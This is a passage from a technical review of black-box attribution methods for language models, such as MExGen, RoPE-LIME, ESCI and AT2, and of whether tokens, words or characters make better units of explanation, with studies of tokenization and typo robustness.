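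At each level, MExGen can use leave-one-out or a more elaborate rule. One of these, C-LIME, fits a linear model as LIME does, but removes at most two or three units at a time and uses about five to ten runs per unit. To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured the area under the curve of the change in output. On questions answered by Llama 3, leave-one-out scored 54.9 and C-LIME 56.4, while PartitionSHAP, an existing method based on Shapley values, scored 38.5 with at least as many runs. On short news summaries, leave-one-out scored 22.1, C-LIME 22.4 and PartitionSHAP 20.2. C-LIME's extra runs therefore improved its scores only slightly over leave-one-out. All these tests measure how well a method predicts the effect of removal, and the scalarizer used to make MExGen's explanations is also used to judge them.

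The alternative that takes the fewest requests is to ask the model which parts of the document it used, which adds only one. With DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, this method scored 10.5 on short news summaries, compared with 12.3 for leave-one-out. On a second set of news articles, the two methods tied at 13.5. With Granite 3.3, a much smaller model, leave-one-out with log-probabilities scored about twice as high as the model's own list.

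### Using a second model

Another way to save requests is to query the closed model once and use a second model for the rest. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) has a closed model write the answer, then uses a smaller open model to calculate how likely that answer would be with parts of the prompt removed. The user gets these probabilities without paying for further requests, and a weighted linear model turns them into scores.

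But the scores describe the small model, so if GPT-4o-mini based its answer on one sentence and Qwen-8B would have relied on another, the explanation points to Qwen's sentence. Rauba and colleagues found weak correlations between models, and although these are noisy, they give no reason to assume that two models depend on the same words.

The tests in the paper can't settle this, because they compare the scores with human labels, not with the words GPT-4o-mini used. For 50 general-knowledge questions, Picov and Goru marked the five words they considered most influential. The chance that a marked word outranked an unmarked one was 0.563 for RoPE-LIME and 0.431 for gSMILE, a 2025 method that queries the closed model again after every change. Both figures are close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

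RoPE-LIME also did better than leave-one-out at finding the sentences that people had marked as evidence in longer texts (0.622 against 0.498 for texts with 9 to 11 sentences). Picov and Goru report the best of several settings for each length, chosen on the same examples, which inflates its scores. In their best setting for 11 sentences, their formula gives about 21 runs, more than leave-one-out needs to remove each sentence once, although they say that the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of sentences.

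A newer method, ESCI, uses only text to train a second model to imitate the connection between a particular model's prompts and answers. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues presented it in August 2026 in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. ESCI first trains a scoring model to tell real pairs of prompt and answer from mismatched ones. It then uses the scoring model to train a small network to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the answer. Training takes 20,000 requests, after which ESCI can explain new prompts without further requests.

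Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI starts saving requests after 20 prompts, compared with a text-only version of LIME that uses 1,000 requests per prompt. But their prompts had about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out would take only 16 requests per prompt. Compared with leave-one-out, ESCI starts saving requests only after 1,250 prompts.

The faithfulness test used Llama 3.1 to write biographies from lists of facts. The model received only the facts that a method had selected, then only the remaining ones, and each new biography was scored on how well it preserved the chosen sentence. The table gives the first score minus the second, so higher is better.

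| Method | Requests per new prompt | Meaning preserved | Similar wording | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | up to 1,000 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching strings | 0 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | 0 | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Simply selecting facts that share strings with the answer beat ESCI on two of the three measures. String matching is easy in biographies that copy names and dates from the prompt, and would be harder in free conversation. The methods also selected different numbers of facts. Selecting more facts leaves fewer for the second biography, which tends to increase the difference between the two biographies, so the table has the same problem that Huang and Chan found in the "soft" measures.

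ESCI learns which sentences go together, mostly without observing what happens when one is missing. In one example, a user asks why people say "half a dozen" and adds "Explain like I'm five." For a sentence in the answer, ESCI gave the added instruction a weight of 0.82, while two large language models gave it 0 and 0.20. Sending the prompt again without the instruction would give direct evidence of which weight was most accurate.

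### Learning to read attention

AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), also does most of its computation in advance, but it needs the model's attention weights. People outside the company that runs a closed model therefore can't use AT2 to explain it, but the company could.

A transformer calculates attention in many parallel units called heads, and averaging their weights gives an unreliable picture of importance. But some heads track what the model is using. When a small model listed the distances of a player's three field goals, one head attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25" in the source text, while others attended to unrelated words. AT2 gives each head a coefficient and scores a piece of text by

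score = Σ (coefficient of the head × attention from that head to the text)

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 times in total. In each run, they blocked attention to a random half of the text and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. Once the coefficients are learned, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

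AT2 predicted the effects of removal better than averaged attention or gradients, and about as well as a method that runs the language model many times on each text and fits a new linear model to the results. If that method uses 32 runs per text, AT2 takes less total computation, including training, after 2,000 texts. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Since AT2 learns to predict the effect of blocking attention, any distortion from blocking carries over into its scores.

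### ReAGent, ContextCite and gSMILE

Several other methods fall between these cases. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) explains one generated token at a time. It starts with random scores, replaces a random 30% of the preceding tokens with words predicted by RoBERTa, and records how much the generated token's probability drops. If the drop is 0.3, for example, each replaced token's score rises by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, before rescaling, and every other token's score falls by the same amount. Over many rounds, the tokens whose replacement lowers the probability most should end up with the highest scores.

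The rounds end when the original token is still among the model's three most likely after RoBERTa replaces the lowest-ranked 70% of the text. If the token is very predictable, the random starting scores may already pass this check, and the published algorithm would then return them unchanged.

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and others (2024), removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results. TokenSHAP (2024) estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt from the similarity between answers.

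| Method | Unit | Replacement operator | Output measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Token | Substitutes from RoBERTa | Probability of the next token | More faithful than seven other methods on six models, by the "soft" measures |
| ContextCite | Usually a sentence | Deletion of random sets | Log-odds of the original answer | Removing text that the model hadn't used could improve its answers |
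| gSMILE | Word | Random changes to the prompt, as in LIME | Distance between generated texts | Slightly worse than chance against human labels in Picov and Goru's test |

Only gSMILE works with text alone. ReAGent and ContextCite need the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. ReAGent's result comes from models with at most 6.7 billion parameters, and the "soft" measures used to evaluate it have the bias that Huang and Chan found.

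### What the scores can show

Deleting part of a prompt and querying the model again can show that the answer depends on that part, but not how the model used it. If removing a patient's name changes the advice, the name affected the output, but the model may have inferred the patient's sex or nationality from it, or merely responded to a differently worded sentence. The result also applies to the whole service, including any hidden instructions or filters the company adds. As Nguyen argues, the user also has to state whether the scores explain the probability of the original answer or the wording of a new one.

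Query access may be enough for an outside audit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that an independent party can choose which text to remove, so the developer can't hide bad behaviour by picking convenient tests. But the auditor doesn't fully control what changes, because deleting a word can alter how the tokenizer splits the text around it. The auditor can't see this when the service returns only an answer.

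## Why a token may be the wrong unit

One response to hidden changes in tokenization is to stop using tokens as the unit of explanation. Instead of removing tokens, someone edits characters or bytes before the tokenizer runs, which is sub-token perturbation. (Computers store text in bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three.) The argument for it has four premises:

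1. An explanation can't show anything smaller than the unit it removes.
2. Token boundaries come from data compression and differ between models.
3. People who use a model through an interface edit characters, not tokens.
4. Editing one character changes less of the text than deleting a word.

The premises about compression and interfaces count against tokens, but they don't favour characters in particular, because anyone can also delete a whole word without knowing the tokenizer. The case for going below the word depends mostly on the other two premises.

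### Details inside a word

Leave-one-out over words gives "illogical" a single score, which can't show whether the model responded to the prefix "il" or to "logical". The method also can't score the digits of "68" separately in the blood pressure reading 68/40, from one of Delaunay's medical notes, or show whether capital letters mattered. Such details can affect the output. Putting the notes in lower case and removing punctuation changed 9% of the urgency levels that Delaunay's smallest model assigned.

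Tokenizers don't reliably separate a negative affix from the rest of a word. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova et al., 2024) examined 2,089 English words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unintended", and checked whether tokenizers keep the affix as a separate token. Even the best tokenizer did so for only about 75% of the words.

| Model | Tokens for "anticlinal" | Negative affixes kept as a token |
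|---|---|---|
| BERT | anti, clin, al | 52% |
| RoBERTa | antic, l, inal | 61% |
| Llama 2 | ant, ic, l, inal | 66% |
| GPT-4 | antic, l, inal | 67% |
| Flan-T5 | anti, clin, al | 75% |

Most failures are tokens that contain the affix and some of the letters next to it. "Illogical", for example, can begin with the token "ill". Suppose a classifier gives "The plot was illogical" a probability of 0.90 for "negative", and we delete different parts of the last word:

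| Deleted part | Remaining text | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The plot was illogical | 0.90 | – |
| The whole word | The plot was | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The token "ill" | The plot was ogical | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The prefix "il" | The plot was logical | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Only the last row shows how much depends on the negation. But the prefix scores twice as much as the word that contains it, so its score can't be a share of the word's score. Deleting "il" puts the opposite word in the sentence, while deleting the whole word leaves no judgement. Numbers have the same problem. Deleting the "1" from a healthy blood pressure of 120/80 gives 20/80, which is a different and impossible reading.

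A more basic objection is that the model receives whole tokens, not letters. Haslett (2025) notes in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* that "government", "governance" and "governor" are each a single token for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, so nothing in the input marks the part they share. If "illogical" were a single token, deleting its prefix would replace that token with another. The score would then compare two tokens, and calling it the importance of "il" would describe the change to the text better than the change in the model's input.

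Models do learn something about the letters inside tokens, though. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that they encode how words are built from characters but don't actively use this knowledge when answering questions about a word's characters. An explanation based on letters could therefore refer to information that the model has but didn't use.

Badly placed boundaries also do less harm than one might expect from the table above. When Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions and two examples, it recognised 89% of the negated words, although its tokenizer kept only 67% of the affixes whole. They found no significant correlation between keeping an affix whole and answering correctly. Of GPT-4's 235 errors, only 17% involved ordinary negations such as "immortal", while many involved words like "downstairs" and "detach", whose negation is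 less obvious.

Truong and colleagues also separated the affix with a hyphen, as in "un-intended". For Llama 2, this raised the share of affixes kept as a token from 66% to 98%, and accuracy on negated words from 77% to 96%. This is some evidence that token boundaries matter, but the hyphen also draws attention to the affix, which could explain the improvement on its own. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 89% to 92%.

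### Boundaries that come from compression

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. For language models, it starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins a frequent pair of neighbours into a new symbol, without regard to meaning, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Haslett reports that GPT-4 splits "misgovern" into "mis", "g" and "overn", and "encodings" into "enc" and "odings". In capitals, "encodings" becomes "EN", "COD" and "INGS", so an explanation that scores each token would give the word two scores in lower case and three in capitals.

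In Chinese, a token boundary can fall inside a character. GPT-4 splits 茶 ("tea") into two tokens, the first covering two of the character's three bytes, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 encode it as one token. Someone who can send only text can't delete either GPT-4 token separately, because the leftover bytes don't form a character. Replacing the last byte can turn 茶 into 茎 ("stem"), so a one-byte edit may substitute a different word.

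Haslett's experiments show that such boundaries can affect what a model does. Most Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a component that often hints at the meaning, such as "grass" in both "tea" and "stem". The standard encoding orders characters by radical, so those that share a radical often begin with the same bytes. Two characters that start with the same GPT-4o token share a radical about 94% of the time, compared with 2% for random pairs.

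Haslett asked the models whether pairs of characters had the same radical. Sharing a first token raised the probability of "yes" by 22 percentage points for GPT-4 and 54 for GPT-4o, after controlling for whether the radicals matched and how similar the characters' meanings were. Llama 3 answered "yes" 43 points more often when the characters shared a first token. GPT-4o's test pairs included the characters for "camel" and "tailbone", which start with the same token but have different radicals ("horse" and "bone"). The test characters differed between models, so these figures don't show which model is most easily misled.

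The effect persisted when the question didn't mention radicals. On a scale from 1 to 5, sharing a first token raised ratings of similarity in meaning by 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama 3. Haslett also found that mismatches between tokens and word endings distorted how the models grouped words in 12 European languages.

These results support tokens as a unit of explanation, at least in cases like these. If a shared token leads GPT-4o to associate "camel" with "tailbone", an explanation that treats each character as a whole can't show why. But a reader would also need to know where the token boundaries are.

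That is possible for some closed models. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and Haslett used them to split the characters for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Other companies may keep theirs private. A service may still report how many tokens a request used, as in a response that Delaunay prints, but the count doesn't show where the text was split.

### What a user can delete

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, mention that a tokenizer can cut "spending" into "_sp" and "ending", where the underscore stands for the space before the word. They don't say which tokenizer does this, and another may well have a single token for such a common word. Where the cut does occur, deleting the token and deleting the letters give different texts:

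| Deleted part | Remaining text |
|---|---|
| None | She is spending the holiday in Rome |
| The word "spending" | She is the holiday in Rome |
| The token "_sp" | She isending the holiday in Rome |
| The letters "sp" | She is ending the holiday in Rome |

Suppose a tokenizer splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending". Someone who controls the model's token input can remove "_sp" and leave "ending" unchanged. A user who deletes the letters "sp" from the text keeps the preceding space, so the tokenizer now processes "ending" as a separate word. If its vocabulary includes "_ending", the model receives that token instead of the original two. The new sentence is also fluent but has a different meaning, so a change in the output would reflect the difference between spending a holiday and ending one, not the absence of two letters.

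The user could imitate the token deletion by typing "isending", but the tokenizer would process that string from scratch and might not split it into "is" and "ending". Sometimes the two kinds of deletion have the same result. Haslett reports that GPT-4 splits "annoyingly" into "annoying" and "ly", so deleting the last two letters should remove one token and leave the other. An outside user who doesn't know the token boundaries can't tell these cases apart.

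One advantage of scoring edits to the text is that anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment. Deleting the word "spending" is as easy as deleting the letters "sp".

### Whether one character is a small change

A one-letter edit can be a large change for the model. Deleting the last letter of "severe" leaves "sever", which is a different word. Conversely, "encodings" and "ENCODINGS" mean the same to a reader but have no GPT-4 tokens in common. Changing one letter can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones, whereas deleting a whole word often leaves the other tokens unchanged.

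Letters are also highly redundant. A reader can recognise "dreadful" with any one of its letters missing, and if the model can too, all eight letters may score close to zero even though the word decides the prediction. Leave-one-out over words had the same problem with "awful" and "dreadful", but with letters it occurs inside nearly every long word. Removing letters in combination would help, but "dreadful" alone has 256 coalitions of letters.

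Cost is another obstacle. If a token averages four characters, a 2,000-token prompt has about 8,000 characters. At the prices assumed earlier, leave-one-out over characters would cost about $20, compared with $5 for tokens. A coarse-to-fine search like MExGen's could avoid most of this cost by testing only the letters of the highest-scoring words.

### The case for larger units

Software for explaining language models mostly lets users combine tokens into larger units rather than split them. Miglani and colleagues added this option to Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. One of their prompts is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". They point out that changing "Palm" alone would produce an unlikely name for a city in Florida and could affect the output in unexpected ways. Editing single letters has the same problem, since it produces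 names like "Pal Coast".

Captum lets the user treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with another city. In Miglani and colleagues' example, the city has a Shapley value of 1.08 for "golfing" and −0.88 for "hiking". These scores are presumably changes in log-probability, although they describe them as effects on probability, which can't change by more than 1. If so, 1.08 corresponds to almost tripling the probability of "golfing".

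Even a whole city name can be too small a unit. Replacing a Florida city with "Seattle" without changing the state gives "Seattle, FL". Miglani and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the city with the state, and the name "Dave" with the pronoun "His", so that each pair is replaced together.

Larger units are also easier to read. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that can score tokens, words or sentences. The library scores words by default because subword tokens can be difficult to interpret, and the paper lists no option for characters.

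*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng et al., 2025) lets users set the unit boundaries themselves. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini correctly advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer doesn't eat raw meat. A sentence-level explanation gave the relevant sentences high scores, but it didn't show whether the model had taken into account that steak tartare was the only dish. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases received high scores, and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

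Fidelity here measures how quickly the prediction changes when the highest-scoring segments are removed, and how quickly it returns when they are put back. Smaller segments have an advantage on this measure because the test can remove a decisive phrase and leave the rest of its sentence in place. The example therefore supports the premise that large units hide details, although the useful details in this case were phrases rather than letters.

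Boyle and colleagues also asked four people who work with AI to choose the most helpful of three explanations. They chose the one with human-made segments in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. These preferences are evidence that people find an explanation plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

### From scores for pieces to scores for words

Researchers who score tokens but want to report words can average a word's token scores, as Zafar and colleagues did, or add them up. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, took the highest score instead. The choice can change which word looks most important. These cuts and scores are invented:

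| Word | Scores of its tokens | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ailments | ai 0.20, lm 0.20, ents 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| severe | severe 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.30 |
| annoyingly | annoying 0.40, ly 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.21 | **0.40** |

Each rule ranks a different word first. Adding favours words with many tokens. Averaging lowers the score of "annoyingly" because its second token hardly matters. If another tokenizer kept the word whole and gave it the same 0.40, its average would be higher. Taking the maximum ignores every token but one. When some scores are negative, the rules can also give the same word opposite signs. If a word's two tokens score 0.30 and −0.35, their maximum is 0.30, which suggests that the word supports the prediction, but their sum is −0.05, which suggests that it counts against it.

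Adding Shapley values within each word makes sense because it preserves their fixed total. Leave-one-out scores have no such total, and none of the three rules necessarily matches the effect of deleting the whole word. Suppose deleting "ailments" lowers the probability by 0.50, but the model can recognise the word from any two of its three tokens, so deleting any one token lowers it by only 0.02. The token scores then add up to only 0.06. Deleting the whole word measures its effect directly. A method that scored letters would face the same choice of rule, with more scores to combine per word.

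The output can also consist of several tokens. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares explanations of how models predict the next word of a story with the brain activity of people listening to it. When the next word has several tokens, the paper explains only the first. GPT-4's first token for "misgovern" is "mis", so an explanation of that token would also apply to any other continuation that starts with it.

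### Words and subwords compared on one model

Delaunay tested whether explanations become less faithful when the unit is a whole word instead of a subword token. The test used 100 texts and the smallest decision model. The table shows the average fall in probability after removing the top-ranked units, for KernelSHAP and for random rankings:

| Task | KernelSHAP, words | KernelSHAP, subwords | Random, words | Random, subwords |
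|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three labels | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.195 | 0.226 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.156 | 0.180 |
| Urgency, three levels | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.056 | 0.101 |
| Urgency, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.052 | 0.076 |

Delaunay reports that the scores for words and subwords differ by no more than 0.03, and concludes that using words does not reduce faithfulness. The difference in the fall in probability is within that limit for all four explanation methods, but the difference in sufficiency slightly exceeds it in two cases. One is LIME on the three urgency levels, where sufficiency was −0.022 with words and 0.015 with subwords (lower is better). Subwords gave worse sufficiency in 14 of 16 comparisons.

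Subwords look slightly worse still when each method is compared with random rankings. Removing random subwords did more damage than removing random words, perhaps because the same share of tokens can break a larger share of words. As a result, every method's margin over random rankings was 0.01 to 0.05 smaller with subwords than with words, on every task.

This is evidence against assuming that smaller units make better explanations, but it comes from one small model. With subwords, KernelSHAP also had to estimate more scores from the same limit of 512 coalitions, so these scores may have contained more sampling error. The experiment didn't include units smaller than a token, and an average over 100 texts would barely change if a single prefix or digit decided the answer in one or two of them.

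### Character-level explanations so far

Character-level explanations exist for small models that read characters directly. In *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, Badger (2022) trained small networks, including transformers, to read each row of a table as a string with a fixed number of characters per column. To explain an output, Badger replaced one to four neighbouring characters at a time (two in the main results) with a symbol that didn't occur in the data, and measured the absolute change in the output.

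In one test, the correct output was always ten times the number in a particular column, so the right explanation was known. Badger averaged the occlusion scores with scores from a gradient method, and for most inputs a character in that column had the highest result. To score a whole column, Badger used the highest score among its characters. Using the mean of the characters' scores instead gave similar results on two other tests, so the choice of rule doesn't always matter as much as in the invented table above.

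In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (2018), Godin and colleagues had already examined whether networks that read words letter by letter predict a word's grammatical properties from the letters that express them, such as those of an ending. They divided the network's internal calculation into contributions from different letters instead of erasing letters, using an approach that Murdoch and colleagues had developed for LSTMs.

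In both studies, the models take characters as input. Replacing one character leaves all the others in place, as a grey square does in an image, and there is no tokenizer to split the text differently afterwards. The results support character-level explanations for character-level models, but they don't show that the same procedure works on a model that receives tokens. For large language models with a tokenizer, published explanations based on erasing characters or bytes seem to be very rare, and there is no established method.

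Delaunay's planted rules suggest a way to test explanations below the token. Some notes contained both the trigger word "velvet" and the near miss "velvety", which was not supposed to count. KernelSHAP and LIME ranked the real trigger first in all 24 of these evaluations, and leave-one-out did so in 23. Word scores were therefore enough to identify the trigger, but they couldn't show that the final "y" stopped "velvety" from counting. To test that, we could take a note that contains "velvety" but not "velvet", delete the "y", and check whether the probability of "immediate" jumps. Deleting any other single letter should have no such effect, because the result, such as "velvty", is not the trigger either.

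## What changed characters and token boundaries do to a model

Deleting the "y" from "velvety" removes whatever information the letter carried, and it may also make the tokenizer split the rest of the word differently. If the model's answer changes, either effect could be responsible. If the answer stays the same, the letter may not have mattered, or the model may have inferred the original word from the remaining letters.

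An edit that changes no words can still have a large effect on a model. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-2 with "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and it gave "one" a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, that probability fell to 0.0000005. GPT-2's tokenizer normally joins a space to the word after it, so a prompt that ends in a separate space is very unusual for the model, although most readers wouldn't notice the space.

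### New boundaries, same letters

A model that accepts tokens directly can receive the same text cut in ways its tokenizer wouldn't choose. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tried such unusual cuts on 20 benchmarks with three models trained to follow instructions. They cut the text more finely than the tokenizer would, either at random places or into single characters. The table gives the share of its normal performance that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks:

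| Model | Random cuts | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had not been trained to handle text split in any of these ways, so Qwen's figures are surprisingly high. But the percentages overstate how much performance the weaker models kept, because guessing also gets some answers right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with one token per character. By this measure it kept 42% of its performance, but 32.4% is only about 7 points better than guessing. Qwen fell from 86.4% to 83.8% on the same questions.

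Boundaries matter more inside numbers. Llama 3.1's tokenizer cuts long numbers into threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes "123", "456" and "7". Cutting from the right, as people do when they write commas, raised the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. This complicates erasure because deleting just the first digit of 1234567 leaves "234" and "567", which replaces every token in the number.

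The model's internal computation changes even when its accuracy hardly does. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) split programming prompts into tokens in many ways and compared the hidden vector at the end of each prompt with the one the usual tokens produce, at different stages of OLMo 2's pretraining. In most layers, the average difference and the spread of the differences shrank as training went on, but neither disappeared. Typos showed a similar pattern. The average difference grew in the final layer, but that layer only normalizes the previous layer's vector, so the growth may be mostly due to a change in scale.

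The remaining differences can change answers. Jain and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token, so only the cuts could make its answers vary. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k different cuts led to a correct answer. The share of solved problems rose with k in mathematics and programming, and the model solved some programming tasks only when the prompt had unusual cuts. A different answer after a letter is deleted therefore does not by itself show that the letter mattered.

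### How a model repairs a word

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single characters and looked for the original tokens inside the models. They compared the hidden vector at each position with the model's stored vectors for all its tokens and listed the five best matches. An original token counted as recovered if it appeared in any of these lists. At the best layer, the models recovered 51.1% to 96.8% of the original tokens, depending on the model and the questions.

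To find out whether the models use these recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. At each character of a word, they subtracted the part of the hidden vector that pointed towards that word. Accuracy fell considerably if they started in the early layers, but hardly changed if they started late, when the model had presumably already used the word. They also stopped the characters of each token from attending to one another in the early layers, which lowered both accuracy and the share of recovered tokens. The main experiments don't compare removing the word with removing an unrelated part of the vector, so some of the damage may come from changing the vectors at all, rather than from losing the word. Still, the two tests together are good evidence that the models put words back together before answering.

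The recovery score is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses, though. On the easier ARC questions, Qwen 2.5 recovered at most 53.8% of tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while a small Llama 3.2 model recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues find that the loss is more closely linked to how early the recovery happens, but only among models of the same family.

Models also seem to treat unusual cuts as spelling mistakes. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word with unusual cuts, and asked which was misspelled. It was right 55.8% of the time, little better than chance, yet it repeated 92.0% of unusually cut words correctly. The version without instruction training repeated 90.8%. But when models without that training continued a text with unusual cuts, they produced strings such as "haviin". Zheng and colleagues suggest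 that these models recognise the words but imitate the supposed mistakes.

Models sometimes write out the repaired text in their answers. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, scrambled the letters of words in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version of almost every scrambled problem before solving it. With half the words scrambled, telling it not to do this lowered its accuracy only from 60.5% to 56.6%, so much of the repair doesn't depend on writing the words out. The rewriting complicates explanations that compare whole answers, because it changes the answer's text even if the solution is the same.

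### Scrambled and missing letters

Zhuo and colleagues tested new boundaries, scrambled letters and typos on the same problems. Their typo procedure deletes one letter of a word, replaces another, swaps two neighbours and inserts a random letter, so each affected word has four typos. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Change to the problem | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 93.6 |
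| Every word cut at a random point | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| One token per character | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| Letters scrambled in 30% of words | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Letters scrambled in every word | 40.7 | 35.8 |
| Four typos in 30% of words | 48.2 | 62.5 |
| Four typos in every word | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Changing only the token boundaries lowers scores by at most about 5 points. Scrambling the letters lowers them far more, and removing or replacing letters lowers them further still. The stronger DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 94.4% on normal text and 90.4% with every word scrambled, but only 16.0% with four typos in every word. A scrambled word still contains the letters needed to rebuild it. Of the four kinds of typo, deletion on its own lowered scores the most, and an explanation based on erasing characters would use deletion.

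Token boundaries that hardly matter in clean text can matter a great deal once the characters are changed. Zhuo and colleagues also inserted the letter "A" after every character, which reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%. Inserting two "A"s each time did less harm. The tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with the letters beside it, and the anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced one token per character.

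In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found large accuracy losses from much lighter noise. They altered 10% of the words, with one typo in each. On GSM8K, swapping neighbouring characters lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 84.5% to 56.9%, and replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key lowered it to 70.6%. Adding fillers such as "um" had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to fragmentation, in which a typo breaks a word into unusual tokens, which then draw attention away from the rest of the prompt.

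Numerals probably explain much of the contrast with the scrambling results. Zhuo and colleagues changed only words made entirely of letters, but the typos in the 2026 study could also fall on numerals. Of the problems a model had solved correctly, it failed 77% when a swap damaged a numeral and 33% when it didn't. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. Fragmentation can't explain such cases because, as Zhu and colleagues note, a damaged numeral is still a valid numeral and too short to break up.

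Their direct test of fragmentation is weak as well. On 500 problems, Llama 3.1 scored 64.2% with keyboard typos and 66.2% with harmless extra words that added the same number of tokens, a difference of ten problems. With swapped letters it scored 68.2%, better than with the extra words. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy by only 5 points and swaps by 1, compared with 18 and 28 in the main experiment, which used the same model, task and rate of typos. In another test, on 100 problems with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, errors typical of scanned text broke up words more than swaps did, yet accuracy was 91% or higher with scanning errors and 79% with swaps.

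The study has better evidence that the location of the damage matters. Zhu and colleagues used mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. Swapping letters in the part needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swapping letters in an equal length of irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5.

Typos also lower the scores of newer models. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9.3 points to keyboard typos over the four benchmarks in that study, and 14.7 points with extended reasoning on. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Noise within and between words, such as typos, extra spaces and split or merged words, lowered scores, and the drop ranged from 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 9.4 for the smallest Llama. These figures count only the most damaging kind of noise for each model and benchmark. Typos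 alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. A single kind of change to the prompts, not always a typo, altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, but Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of these ranking changes may be due to chance.

| | Zhuo and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | School mathematics | School mathematics, reading and common sense | Multiple-choice questions |
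| Models | Qwen3, Llama and DeepSeek | Four open models of 7–9B, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | Qwen, Llama, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Noise | Scrambled letters or four typos, in 30% to 100% of words | One typo in 5% to 30% of words | Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words |

The studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Models can often rebuild a damaged word if its letters are still there or the context makes it obvious. They do worse when the lost information was stated only once and nothing else in the prompt implies it, such as a quantity in a math problem.

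### One letter, one word and one harmless edit

To tell whether a model repaired a word or didn't need it, we can compare several edits. Suppose a hospital's model receives the note "She has severe chest pain and came with her sister" and returns the probability that the case is urgent. The figures are invented:

| Change to the note | Probability of "urgent" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
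| "severe" becomes "sevre" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| An underscore replaces "severe" | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| "sister" becomes "sistr" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| An underscore replaces "sister" | 0.89 | 0.01 |

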